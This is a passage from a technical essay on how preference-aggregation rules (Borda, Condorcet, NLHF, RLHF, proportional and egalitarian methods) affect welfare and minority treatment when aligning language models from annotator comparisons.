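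Even with unlimited noisy labels, a developer can't always tell which response has higher average welfare. Suppose 90 of 100 annotators slightly prefer X to Y, by 0.044, and the other 10 prefer Y by 1. At β = 5, X wins half of all comparisons, but Y has higher average welfare, by 0.06. If every annotator's preference is reversed, so that 90 slightly prefer Y and 10 strongly prefer X, X still wins half of all comparisons but now has higher average welfare.

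Halpern and colleagues explain that such pairs of populations exist unless choice probability is a linear function of utility difference. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, with at least two responses and two types of annotator, no method can reliably learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, whatever continuous model describes the choices. This extends a result that Siththaranjan and colleagues proved for annotators who never make errors.

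The 51/49 example at β = 5 is thus a favourable case, because the difference in welfare between A and B is large enough to show in the win rates. However, the developer cannot tell this from the win rates alone.

### How much welfare a rule can lose

Distortion measures how bad a rule's selection can be when the rule can't always find the best response. It is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare a method achieves. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate it for the main training methods. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each annotator follows their own Bradley–Terry model, with the same β for all annotators. They consider one prompt at a time and state their main results for unlimited comparisons. Unless they say otherwise, they draw both responses in a pair independently from D.

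| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | (½ + o(1))β | (½ + o(1))β |
| RLHF and DPO | between (1 − o(1))β and O(β²) | at least e^Ω(β) |
| Any method, with one comparison per annotator | at least (½ + o(1))β | at least (½ + o(1))β |

The o(1) terms vanish as β grows, O(β²) means at most a constant times β², and e^Ω(β) means at least exponential growth in β. Without a KL limit, RLHF selects the Borda winner, so RLHF's first entry is also the distortion of Borda's rule. NLHF, which trains a model toward the equilibrium of a game based on win rates, achieves the best possible guarantee.

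The proof for NLHF replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. Let L = ¼, the slope of the curve at zero, and let ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β, its average slope between 0 and β. For any two responses,

P(y ≻ z) − ½ ≤ β · ( L · W(y) − ℓ · W(z) ).

If y wins at least half the time against z, the left-hand side is not negative, so W(z) is at most L/ℓ times W(y). The model that NLHF produces wins at least half the time on average against any permitted opponent, including the one with the highest average welfare. Its distortion is therefore at most

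L/ℓ = (β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

At β = 5, the bound is about 2.5. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a slightly lower β is plausible. If annotators choose the worst possible response over the best one in 1 percent of comparisons between them, β is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

The same argument covers a Condorcet winner, because it wins at least half the time against every other response. Any Condorcet-consistent rule therefore has this guarantee whenever there is a Condorcet winner. This is an unexpected point in the criterion's favour, since the utilitarian objection is that majority votes don't reflect strength of preference.

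Borda's rule has a weaker guarantee because its winner may lose to the best response head to head, so the proof has to compare each of them with a random draw from D. The Borda winner wins at least half the time against such a draw, so the draw's average welfare is at most L/ℓ times the Borda winner's. The Borda winner's average win rate is also at least as high as that of the response with the highest welfare. Combining the two facts introduces the factor L/ℓ twice, which gives an upper bound of (L/ℓ)², or about 6.4 at β = 5. Gölz and colleagues also prove that, with three or more responses, Borda's worst case is always worse than NLHF's. They do not establish whether Borda's worst case grows in proportion to β or to β².

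The lower bound for all methods uses populations much like the one that judged X and Y. Suppose there are 100 responses. Ten annotators give one response a utility of 1 and the rest 0, while the other 90 give that response 0 and the rest 0.044. At β = 5, every pair splits evenly, so win rates can't be used to identify the special response, even though its average welfare is 0.1, two and a half times that of any other. If each annotator makes several comparisons, an elaborate method might identify it by using information about which labels come from the same person. However, the bound still applies to any rule that gives little probability to a response that loses every head-to-head vote, because a small change to the utilities would make the best response lose every vote. NLHF and Borda's rule are both rules of this kind.

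### When the KL limit makes RLHF much worse

RLHF's exponential distortion arises when the developer collects comparisons on responses that the starting model rarely gives. A small version of Gölz and colleagues' construction has three responses, X, Y and Z. Of 100 annotators, 97 assign X, Y and Z utilities of 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other three assign them 0, 1 and 0. Suppose that β = 5 and 99 percent of the sampled responses are Z.

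Both X and Y usually lose to Z, but Y wins 3.6 percent of the time and X only 3.2 percent, because three annotators love Y. Since nearly all comparisons involve Z, the fitted reward is higher for Y than for X. This does harm only if the model cannot learn to answer Z. Suppose the starting model gives X and Y almost half the time each and Z almost never, and the KL limit keeps Z rare. RLHF then moves nearly all the probability to Y, whose average welfare is 0.03, compared with 0.194 for X. With β = 10 and similar but more extreme numbers, the ratio between the two welfares can reach about 500.

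NLHF avoids this because it compares the model with opponents under the same limit, so Y has to compete with X directly. If the developer uses correlated draws for the two responses in a pair, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound for any given β.

A developer who reuses another team's comparisons or reward model may face such a mismatch, although probably a less extreme one. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the starting model itself. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues return to the exponential result in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, where they analyze reward clipping, which caps how extreme a reward can be. In their subtitle, they call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential result is best taken as a warning about mismatched data rather than a description of RLHF in general.

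### The limits of a worst-case measure

Distortion ranks methods by how they perform on their worst-case populations, however unlikely those populations are. This can favor a method that few social choice theorists would recommend. Gölz and colleagues report that when voters submit error-free rankings, as in the older theory of distortion, Borda's rule and every Condorcet-consistent rule have infinite distortion, and the best deterministic rule is plurality. The results are more sensible when labels are noisy, but the guarantee weakens as the noise disappears. At β = 50, L/ℓ is 25, so a Condorcet winner is guaranteed to provide only 4 percent of the best achievable welfare, although A provides 54 percent in the first population.

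Dai and Fleisig have another reason to doubt that the measure carries over directly to RLHF. Classical distortion assumes that voters report on a fixed list of options without error, whereas annotators see only a few of the endless possible responses. They also point out that labels can misrepresent what people care about. An annotator may prefer both longer answers and answers without gender stereotypes, but care far more that the model learns the second preference. Distortion bounds based on label noise do not account for this mismatch.

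The bounds are less pessimistic for populations that have something in common. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, compare the best single response with an ideal in which each annotator gets their own favourite. If the best response falls short of this ideal by R on average, a response that no alternative beats is at most (L/ℓ − 1) · R below the best response. In both versions of the 51/49 example, R is about 0.05, so at β = 5 a Condorcet winner is at most 0.08 below the best response.

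Brodkey and colleagues also measured welfare directly, using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person, trained on these comparisons, and evaluated the results on held-out ratings. For the group that fared worst under NLHF, the best fixed choice provided 1.28 times as much welfare on average as NLHF did. A method that could give different groups different coffees reduced this ratio to 1.08. Choosing among four coffees is much easier than working with open-ended text, but the figures suggest that typical losses are far smaller than the worst case.

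### Which rule does better on average

For typical populations, the older literature tends to favour Borda's rule. In 1984, Samuel Merrill simulated elections with randomly generated utilities and found that, of the rules he tested, Borda's came closest to the highest average utility. José Apesteguia, Miguel Ballester and Rosa Ferrer explained this theoretically in 2011 by showing that if utilities are independent draws from one distribution, the rule with the highest expected average welfare is a scoring rule, and if that distribution is uniform, it is Borda's.

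If an annotator's utilities for three responses are independent draws between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, the expected values of the highest, middle and lowest are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Someone who knows only the rankings should therefore assign each response the value for its place in each annotator's ranking, then average across annotators. Because the three values are equally spaced, this produces the Borda order. For the 51/49 rankings, expected average welfare is 0.62 for B, 0.51 for A and 0.37 for C.

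B's advantage doesn't depend on the uniform distribution. If an annotator's last choice is worth 0 and their first is worth 1, and s is the expected value of their second choice, then A's expected welfare is 0.51 and B's is 0.49 + 0.51s. B is ahead whenever s is above about 0.04, so A has higher expected welfare only if annotators value their second choice hardly more than their last.

The assumption that most needs scrutiny is that the same s applies to everyone. It would fail if B and C were two wordings of the same answer. The 51 would then rank B second but barely prefer it to C, while for the 49 the large gap would be between C and A. The vote would effectively be 51 to 49 between two answers, and A would have slightly higher expected welfare. Responses sampled from one model often resemble each other in this way. Expected welfare would not change if everyone in a bloc had identical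 utilities, because the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on whether its terms are correlated.

The average-case results also assume error-free rankings, the setting where Condorcet winners do worst on welfare. When labels are as noisy as at β = 5, both rules select the better response in both versions of the example, so Borda's rule would probably have a smaller average-case advantage.

### Maskin's defence of Borda

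The economist Eric Maskin defended Borda's rule in 2025 without assuming anything about how utilities are distributed. He argues that Arrow's independence condition is too strict because it prevents a rule from using any evidence of how strongly people feel. His weaker condition still keeps some irrelevant options from affecting the result. It requires two elections to rank A and B the same way if each voter ranks A and B in the same order in both elections and places the same number of options between them in both. He proves that Borda's rule is the only one that satisfies this condition, Arrow's other requirements, May's conditions for majority rule and a mild consistency condition.

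Under the weaker condition, C can affect the choice between A and B only by moving into or out of a position between them in someone's ranking. Suppose the 49 had ranked B over A over C. Nobody would then place C between A and B, and Borda's rule would follow the majority, with 151 points for A and 149 for B. In the actual example, the 49 place C between B and A, which is enough to make B win.

Maskin's theorem is a strong reply to the claim that any influence of C is a defect. But his condition only permits a rule to respond to strength of preference. It can't make the number of responses between A and B a good measure of that strength. In the second population, the response between B and A corresponds to a difference of only 0.1. Voters in an election also know the list of candidates, whereas a developer decides how many responses to sample and can accidentally put more of them between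 A and B.

### Averaging rewards across types of annotator

If neither rule reliably maximizes average welfare, a developer could try to estimate average welfare directly. Shirali and colleagues argue that this is the right target for a single model that has to serve everyone. They divide annotators into types with similar rewards. Under a Bradley–Terry model, only differences in reward affect the labels, so comparisons determine each type's rewards only up to an added constant. They prove that a combined score gives the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with the data only if it is a weighted sum of the types' rewards, apart from a constant. A plain average over annotators is the natural choice, since any other weights would count some people more than others.

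A rule that instead maximizes the utility of the worst-off annotator selects B in the first population, where B's lowest utility is 0.9. If we add 10 to all the utilities of the 49, every label probability stays the same, but the lowest utility is now 1 for A and 0.9 for B, so the rule selects A. The response with the highest average utility doesn't change, because the constant raises every response's average equally. Comparisons alone therefore can't determine which response is best for the worst-off annotator. This doesn't show that an average is fair, and a developer with egalitarian aims could collect better data.

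Shirali and colleagues object that DPO and RLHF favour mediocre responses because they follow the Borda order. In one of their examples, three equally common types of annotator judge summaries. The first type gives short, medium and long summaries rewards of 0, 1 and 4, the second 4, 1 and 0, and the third 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but the medium summary has the highest Borda score. It is also the Condorcet winner, with a win rate of 50.3 percent against each of the others, so a Condorcet-consistent method would choose it too. It is debatable whether the medium summary is mediocre, since it is the only one that every type gives a positive reward.

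Another of their examples favours Condorcet. One type gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally common type gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average and narrowly wins both its head-to-head contests. If the developer raises the third response's share of the sample from 2 to 4 percent, the Borda winner changes from the second response to the first, but neither average welfare nor the Condorcet winner depends on how often a response appears.

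To show that such differences occur outside constructed cases, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated Republicans, Democrats and everyone else as three types. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda score, while "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. They chose this question for illustration, and respondents were reporting their own plans, not judging which answer everyone should receive. The example shows that the two scores can rank answers differently for real distributions of opinion, but not how often they would do so for a model's responses.

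### Whether utilities can be compared between people

An average adds one person's utility to another's. In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins objected that no observation can show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, and many economists have since preferred to work with rankings alone. The same problem arises in preference data, because a label's probability depends only on β, the annotator's sharpness, multiplied by a difference in utility. Two annotators would have the same label probabilities if one had utilities ten times as far apart but one tenth the β.

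Suppose this is true of the 49 in the second population. Their real utilities for A, B and C would be 0, 1 and 0.5, the same as those of the 49 in the first population. Their β would be 0.5 instead of 5. Average welfare would be 0.51 for A and 0.541 for B, so B would be better. No number of repeated comparisons could reveal this. The calculations above avoid the problem only by assuming that everyone has the same β, and therefore that people who choose with equal consistency care equally.

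That assumption can fail because some annotators work more carefully than others, and because some differences are hard to see even when a lot depends on them. Suppose that in the first population the 51 are careful, with β = 50, and the 49 are hurried, with β = 1. The developer would then see A win 64 percent of comparisons with B, although A's average welfare is about half of B's.

A utilitarian can reply that people routinely compare each other's gains and losses, and that a rough comparison is better than none. Anyone who has to decide which of two patients' pain to relieve first, or which of two children to disappoint, makes such a comparison without a theory of measurement. Majority rule also makes one if its purpose is to promote welfare, because it then treats all preferences as equally strong.

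Defenders of Condorcet have a better answer if they say the purpose of majority rule is to treat annotators as equals. On their view, annotators have equal standing, so a person who feels strongly doesn't deserve extra votes. The rule also gives nobody a reason to exaggerate how strongly they prefer their favourite. The position is coherent, but it accepts that the 49 in the first population may lose everything for a tiny gain to the 51.

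### Recording strength directly

A developer who wants to account for strength of preference can ask annotators to score responses, but *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) notes that annotators often find it unclear how to put a number on a response, even on a scale with only a few points. The paper instead asks how much people would pay for one response over another, and it provides a dataset of these judgments. Money gives everyone a common unit, though a dollar means less to a rich annotator than to a poor one. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* also observes that two earlier methods take strength of preference from a reward model trained on plain comparisons, so they can't recover what those comparisons left out.

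Another option is to ask each person to compare the same pair repeatedly. Gölz and colleagues point out that with many independent labels for each pair, a developer could recover that person's utilities up to an added constant. A few labels may not be enough. In the example where 90 annotators slightly prefer X and 10 strongly prefer Y, asking everyone twice produces "X both times" and "Y both times" equally often. With three independent labels, 17.7 percent of annotators choose Y every time and 15.4 percent choose X every time, a difference that reveals which group has the stronger preference. People also remember their earlier answers, so repeated labels are rarely independent.

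Comparisons of different pairs can help too. Halpern and colleagues report that under mild conditions, in models where utility is linear in known features, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify how preferences are distributed across the population. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can do something similar. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same annotator to estimate how much utility differences vary between people, and add a correction for this variation to DPO. The correction is approximate, but it requires only a record of which two labels came from the same annotator.

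When every type of annotator labels every pair, Shirali and colleagues can learn the average exactly by using only the pairs on which all types agree. This works because, in the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of everyone picking y rather than everyone picking y′ depend only on the sum of the utility differences. For example, with one annotator from each bloc and β = 5, both choose B about 90 times as often as both choose A in the first population, and both choose A about 55 times as often as both choose B in the second. The method discards most of the data, since the two annotators agree on only 38 percent of these pairs, and agreement becomes rarer with more types. Shirali and colleagues prove that no exact method of this direct kind can use the remaining data. To use that data, a developer has to train a separate reward model for each type.

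Response times are easy to record. Halpern and colleagues cite recent work showing that these times can provide information about strength of preference that labels leave out, since people tend to decide faster when they clearly prefer one option. But annotators may also answer quickly because they are careless, or slowly because the responses are long.

All of these methods still require comparing utilities between people. In a case like the 51/49 example, however, the developer only needs to know which bloc cares more. Asking each annotator whether their choice was much better or only slightly better than the alternative would probably distinguish the first population from the second.

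## Narrow majorities and the annotators they outvote

In the 51/49 example, a Condorcet-consistent rule gives 49 annotators the response they like least. That may be acceptable on a single prompt, since any choice would disappoint someone. But a model answers many prompts, and if the same 49 disagree with the same 51 on all of them, the 49 get their last choice every time. The objection is that a lead of two annotators in a hundred should not let one group decide every answer.

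This objection concerns who bears the losses rather than their total size, which distinguishes it from the utilitarian objection. If all 100 annotators care equally about every prompt, average welfare may slightly favour the response that the 51 prefer, but the model still serves those 51 people perfectly and the other 49 not at all. The objection applies more to the people the annotators represent than to the annotators themselves, who may never use the model.

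### The same losers every time

Suppose 100 annotators compare two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and split 51 to 49 every time. If the split forms at random on each prompt, every annotator is in the majority about 510 times, and almost none fewer than 460 times. If the same 51 always agree, they are in the majority all 1,000 times and the other 49 never are. Both cases produce the same win rates, so a developer who keeps only win rates can't tell a persistent minority from a shifting one.

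The difference matters because majority rule is usually defended on the grounds that people who lose one vote can expect to win others. The legal scholar Lani Guinier argued in the 1990s that majority rule loses much of its claim to fairness when the same group always wins.

Majority rule can also disappoint most people when there are no permanent blocs. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1976 that a majority of voters can be on the losing side of a majority of issues. Suppose 100 annotators judge three prompts with two responses each. Forty side with the majority on all three prompts. The other 60 form three groups of 20, and each group sides with the majority on only one prompt, different for each group. Every prompt then has a majority of 60 to 40, but 60 annotators lose on two of the three prompts.

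Carl Wagner showed in 1983 that Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the majorities average at least three quarters. If more than half of the annotators lost on more than half of the prompts, more than a quarter of all judgments would be on the losing side, and the average majority would be below three quarters.

Majorities of 51 to 49 are far below that threshold, and they allow an extreme version. Suppose 100 annotators judge 97 prompts. Three annotators always side with the majority, and each of the other 97 loses on 49 prompts, arranged so that every prompt has exactly 49 losers. These 97 annotators lose on most prompts, but each still wins on 48, so they have a much weaker complaint than a group that never wins. Selecting the majority's response minimizes the number of losing judgments on each prompt, but it does nothing to spread the losses among annotators.

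Borda's rule gives the same results here, because it agrees with majority rule whenever there are only two responses.

### Whether Borda's rule protects minorities

With three responses, Borda's rule protects the minority in the 51/49 example by selecting B, which nobody ranks last. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as generally favouring a compromise that no subgroup strongly objects to.

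That tendency does not always hold. Suppose 60 annotators rank A over B over C and 40 rank C over B over A. A gets 120 Borda points, B gets 100 and C gets 80. Borda's rule selects A, as Condorcet consistency also requires, even though 40 annotators rank A last and everyone ranks B second.

When two blocs have exactly opposite rankings, the majority's favourite wins under Borda even at 51 to 49, and even with a dozen compromise responses ranked between the two blocs' favourites. Each step down the majority's ranking loses a response more points from the larger bloc than it gains from the smaller one. In the original example, B, the minority's favourite, wins only because the majority ranks it second. A would have won if the majority had been more than two thirds.

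Borda's rule can even treat a minority worse than a Condorcet-consistent rule does. Suppose 46 annotators rank B over A over C, 46 rank C over A over B, five rank A over B over C, and three rank B over C over A. A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, so a Condorcet-consistent rule selects A, which only three annotators rank last. But B has 103 Borda points to A's 102 and C's 95, so Borda's rule selects B, which 46 annotators rank last.

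| Rankings | Condorcet winner | Annotators who rank it last | Borda winner | Annotators who rank it last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 ABC, 49 BCA | A | 49 | B | 0 |
| 60 ABC, 40 CBA | A | 40 | A | 40 |
| 46 BAC, 46 CAB, 5 ABC, 3 BCA | A | 3 | B | 46 |

In the last row, the Condorcet winner is the compromise response, but Borda's rule selects one that nearly half the annotators rank last.

In the 51/49 example, Borda's protection of the minority also depends on the majority ranking honestly. If the 51 falsely rank B below C, A has 102 points, C has 100 and B has 98, so Borda's rule selects A. Under a Condorcet-consistent rule, the 51 have no reason to lie because they already get their favourite, and the 49 can't change the result whatever they submit. A developer who wants to protect minorities needs a rule designed for that purpose.

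### One response cannot be proportional

If a model always gives the same response to a prompt, people who prefer a different one never get it, whether they are 1 percent of the population or 49 percent. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, add that the result is unstable. When people are split almost evenly between two responses, a tiny shift in opinion can take the model from never giving one of them to always giving it. They want the model to give each response with a probability that reflects how many people support it.

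NLHF doesn't do this either, because it gives a Condorcet winner all the probability. Liu and colleagues present NLHF as a way to preserve minority preferences without an explicit penalty, but it mixes responses only when no Condorcet winner exists. Whether one exists depends little on the size of a minority.

A KL penalty leaves some variety in the answers, but their proportions can differ from the annotators' preferences. Suppose annotators prefer one response to another by 60 to 40, so the fitted rewards differ by 0.41. If the starting model gives each response a probability of one half, exact RLHF gives the majority's response 60 percent at τ = 1 and 98 percent at τ = 0.1. Researchers use the term "preference collapse" when the trained model favours the popular response far more than the annotators do, even though the reward model describes their preferences perfectly. The starting model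 also skews the proportions. If it already gives the majority's response 90 percent, the trained model gives it 93 percent at τ = 1.

### Matching the annotators' preferences

Xiao and colleagues turn proportionality into a requirement they call preference matching. If three annotators prefer y and two prefer y′, the model should answer y 60 percent of the time and y′ 40 percent of the time. With more responses, a rule must return the distribution p that satisfies

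p(y) / ( p(y) + p(y′) ) = P(y ≻ y′) for every pair of responses,

whenever such a distribution exists. They prove that one exists exactly when a Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators, in which case p(y) is proportional to exp( r(y) ).

They also prove that RLHF satisfies the requirement, but the proof concerns probabilities computed directly from the rewards. As the figures for two responses show, the trained model matches those probabilities only under special conditions. Shi and colleagues report that Jiancong Xiao and co-authors had already solved this problem with a small change to the RLHF objective, replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its answers. With a weight of one on the bonus, the optimal model's probability for each response y is proportional to exp(r(y)), whatever the starting model was.

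Preference matching requires nothing in the 51/49 example, because no Bradley–Terry model fits it. The 60/40 example escapes it too. A would need odds of 1.5 to 1 against B, and B the same odds against C, so A would need odds of 2.25 to 1 against C, but annotators prefer A to C by only 1.5 to 1. (Xiao and colleagues propose another requirement, preference equivalence, which gives equal probability to responses that occupy interchangeable positions in the rankings. Neither example contains such a pair.)

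For populations like these, Xiao and colleagues propose group preference matching. Divide the annotators into groups that each fit a Bradley–Terry model, find the matching distribution for each group, and average the distributions in proportion to the groups' sizes:

p = Σ (size of group k / number of annotators) · pₖ.

In the 51/49 example, the two blocs are the natural groups. One contributes A and the other B, so the model answers A 51 percent of the time and B 49 percent.

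Xiao and colleagues prove that a suitable division always exists when annotators have complete rankings, and that every suitable division gives the same distribution. The second claim fails in the 60/40 example if a group fits the model whenever the model can match the group's win rates. Treating each annotator as a separate group gives A 60 percent and C 40 percent. Another division groups all 40 annotators who rank C first with 40 of those who rank A first. Every pair of responses in that group has a win rate of one half, so equal rewards fit it and each response gets a third of its weight. Adding the remaining 20 annotators gives A 47 percent, and B and C 27 percent each.

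The claim does hold if the model has to match how often each complete ranking occurs in the group. Every suitable division then gives each response its share of first-place rankings. Xiao and colleagues suggest that share as an approximation and show how to weight the Bradley–Terry loss so that the fitted rewards reproduce it, which standard RLHF does not do.

Answering in proportion to first choices is the same as letting a randomly chosen annotator decide, a rule known as random dictatorship. It guarantees every minority its share, but it ignores second choices, so it can be worse for every annotator than a good compromise. In the 60/40 example, suppose everyone values their first choice at 1, B at 0.9 and their last choice at 0. Random dictatorship never selects B, and it gives the 60 an expected utility of 0.6 and the 40 an expected utility of 0.4. Always answering B would give everyone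 0.9.

### Whether a game can produce matching

NLHF does not produce the matching distribution even when a Bradley–Terry model is true, so Shi and colleagues ask whether a different payoff could. They assume that the target distribution p gives every response a positive probability. A response earns a constant C against itself, and its payoff against any other response depends smoothly on the ratio of their target probabilities:

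payoff(y, z) = f( p(y) / p(z) ), for y different from z.

Win rates under a Bradley–Terry model depend only on this ratio, so the assumption covers every smooth function Ψ of the win rate. C and f must not depend on p or the number of responses n, because a developer knows neither in advance. Shi and colleagues prove that no such payoff makes p the unique equilibrium for every possible p.

The argument starts from a condition that uniqueness imposes. A model that answers according to p must earn the same average payoff against every opposing response. For this to hold for every p, f must have the form

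f(t) = a · log t + d + c / t

for some constants a, c and d. Substituting this into the condition forces a = 0 and C − d + c(n − 1) = 0. The second equation has to hold for every n, so c = 0 and d = C. All payoffs are then identical, every model is an equilibrium, and p is not unique.

Shi and colleagues note that a payoff can produce matching if it depends on n, the number of possible responses, but for a language model that number is enormous and unknown. The theorem covers only games without regularization, so adding an entropy bonus is an easier way around it. Suppose a Bradley–Terry model is true, the payoff is the log-odds of winning, and each player gets an entropy bonus with a weight of one. A player's payoff is then its own reward minus the opponent's, so each player does best by choosing probabilities proportional to exp( r(y) ), which is the matching distribution. The theorem rules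 out matching from this payoff alone, so the result depends on the entropy bonus.

### Estimating each group's share from win rates

Random dictatorship requires knowing how many annotators rank each response first, which can't always be worked out from win rates. Suppose half of the annotators rank A over B over C and the rest rank them in reverse. Every win rate is one half, and nobody ranks B first. If half instead rank B over A over C and the rest rank C over A over B, every win rate is still one half, but now A is the response nobody ranks first.

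Kim and colleagues therefore ask for less. Let w(y) be the share of annotators who rank y first. A rule satisfies population-proportional alignment with strength α if

π(y) ≥ α · w(y) for every response y,

where α is above zero and at most 1, and may vary with the population. At α = 1 this is random dictatorship. At α = 0.5, every response gets at least half of its proportional share.

Even the weakest version of proportional alignment conflicts with Condorcet consistency. In the 51/49 example, Condorcet consistency requires B to have a probability of zero, while proportional alignment requires at least 0.49α. Borda's rule and maximal lotteries also fail proportional alignment for every α.

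The method Kim and colleagues propose uses an upper bound on w(y), the share of annotators who rank y first. These annotators all prefer y to every other response, so w(y) can't exceed u(y), y's lowest win rate. The model answers y with probability u(y) divided by the sum of these bounds over all responses, which gives every response at least 1 / Σu of its proportional share. The developer can compute this guarantee from the win rates.

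In the 51/49 example the bounds are 0.51 for A, 0.49 for B and 0 for C. They add up to 1, so the model reproduces the true shares exactly. In the 60/40 example they are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, and the model answers A 43 percent of the time, and B and C 29 percent each. A and C each get about 71 percent of their proportional shares. Nobody ranks B first, and the method can't identify it as a compromise. B benefits because the win rates are also consistent with a population in which 40 annotators rank it first.

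Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on win rates can guarantee more than 2/M of the proportional share in every population with M responses. This limit falls from 20 percent for ten responses to 2 percent for a hundred.

They also limit how much a group can gain by lying about its preferences. A group with share w can never raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2, and the most it can reach is usually much lower. In the 51/49 example, the minority can't raise B's probability above 49 percent.

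A developer who wants something between proportionality and Condorcet consistency can make the probabilities proportional to u(y) · exp( κ · u(y) ). (Kim and colleagues write β for κ.) As κ grows, the method approaches the minimax rule, which selects the Condorcet winner. In the 51/49 example, A's probability rises from 51 percent at κ = 0 to 56 percent at κ = 10 and 88 percent at κ = 100.

### What the experiments measured

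Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, sampling 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs. They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on simulated preferences among ten colours and on comparisons of answers that differed in expertise or style. The table gives the win rate against a baseline (a random film or the untrained model) and the achieved α. α is the smallest fraction of its proportional share that any response or group received.

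| Task | Method | Win rate against baseline | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Proportional method, κ = 0 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Films | RLHF | 0.78 | 0 |
| Films | NLHF | 0.77 | 0 |
| Colours | Proportional method, κ = 0 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Colours | DPO | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Expertise | Proportional method, κ = 0 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Expertise | DPO | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Style | Proportional method, κ = 0 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
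| Style | DPO | 0.85 | 0.38 |

The film results support the theory. RLHF and NLHF gave some people's favourite films zero probability, while the proportional method gave every film at least 49 percent of its share. Its lower win rate is less informative than it looks, because a film's win rate against a random film is its Borda score, so standard RLHF gets the best possible result on this measure by construction.

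The language model results are weaker. With ten colours, at least one colour received only 9 percent of its share even under the proportional method. On expertise, the method was barely more proportional than DPO. Another language model, GPT-4.1, supplied the expertise and style comparisons and also classified the trained model's answers, so these tests did not measure disagreement between people. Kim and colleagues attribute the small differences to noise in the classification and call their findings initial evidence that the method scales. They acknowledge that measuring proportionality in open-ended text is an unsolved problem.

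### Several reward models instead of one

Another approach is to keep the disagreement in the reward itself. Many methods sort annotators into clusters, by demographics or by patterns in their labels, and train a reward model for each cluster. Halpern and colleagues describe a method by four of their number that skips the clustering. It fits a small set of reward models, r₁ to r_K, with weights λ₁ to λ_K that add up to 1, so that their combined votes reproduce the annotators' win rates:

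Σ λₖ · 1[ rₖ(y) > rₖ(y′) ] ≈ P(y ≻ y′) for every pair of responses.

The term in brackets is 1 when reward model k prefers y and 0 otherwise. Each reward model is internally consistent, and the set as a whole is calibrated to the disagreement among annotators.

In the 51/49 example, exact calibration recovers the two blocs from anonymous comparisons. All annotators prefer B to C, so every reward model has to rank B above C. A's win rates against B and C are equal, so no reward model can place A between them. That leaves two rankings, A over B over C with a weight of 0.51 and B over C over A with a weight of 0.49.

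The 60/40 example has no such unique answer. A set with the two true rankings is calibrated. So is a set that puts a weight of 0.4 on B over C over A, 0.4 on A over C over B, and 0.2 on A over B over C. A developer who got the second set would conclude that 40 percent of people like B best, and would never offer C to the 40 annotators who prefer it. Calibrated win rates therefore don't guarantee that the reward models correspond to real groups.

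Having several reward models lets the developer decide later how to use them. Halpern and colleagues list several options: show the user a range of answers, write a statement that the different sides could accept, choose the model that fits a user's stated preference, or sample among the models. They consider sampling particularly valuable for creative work, where a single model tends to repeat the same few high-scoring responses.

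### Serving the worst-off group

An egalitarian developer can use separate reward models differently, by choosing the answers that make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible:

maximize over π the minimum over groups g of E[ r_g(y) ], where y comes from π.

Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, MaxMin-RLHF, in 2024. With known utilities, it handles both versions of the 51/49 example well. When the 51 barely prefer A to B, the egalitarian optimum is to answer B about 91 percent of the time and A otherwise. When the 49 barely prefer B to A, it is to answer A 90 percent of the time and B otherwise. But the developer has to know how well off each group is, and can't learn this from comparisons alone.

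The egalitarian objective also ignores group size. Suppose 99 annotators value A at 1 and C at 0, and one annotator has the opposite utilities. If A and C are the only responses, the egalitarian optimum is to give each half the time, as it would be if the groups were equal in size. Proportional alignment would give C 1 percent of the time. Egalitarian training is therefore very sensitive to how the developer defines a group, and a single careless or malicious annotator can count as a group.

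### The majoritarian replies

Defenders of majority rule can object that sampling is wrong for some prompts. If 49 percent of annotators have the wrong date for a treaty, a proportional model gives the wrong date 49 percent of the time. The problem is worse for safety, because any user can ask repeatedly until the model gives a response that only a minority prefers. Suppose 5 percent of annotators prefer a response with instructions for making a weapon, and the model gives it 5 percent of the time. A user who asks 14 times has a better than even chance of getting the instructions.

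Liu and colleagues say that suppressing minority preferences is a concern mainly when a prompt asks for an opinion rather than a fact. But the formal requirements of Xiao and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues contain no exception for factual prompts. A developer would have to choose which prompts to apply them to, and people disagree about which are suitable. This objection rules out proportionality as a universal rule, but proportionality could still suit poems, tone and contested matters of taste.

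Sampling is also a clumsy way to serve minorities, because it gives the minority's answer to users at random rather than to the minority. Suppose users divide as the annotators do in the 51/49 example. If the model always answers A, 51 percent of users get their favourite. If it answers A 51 percent of the time and B 49 percent, each user gets their favourite about half the time. This is fairer, and it lowers the average share of users who get their favourite by only about one percentage point. With a 75/25 split, though, sampling lowers that share from 75 to 62.5 percent. If the model had information about which group each user belonged to, it could give all of them their favourite.

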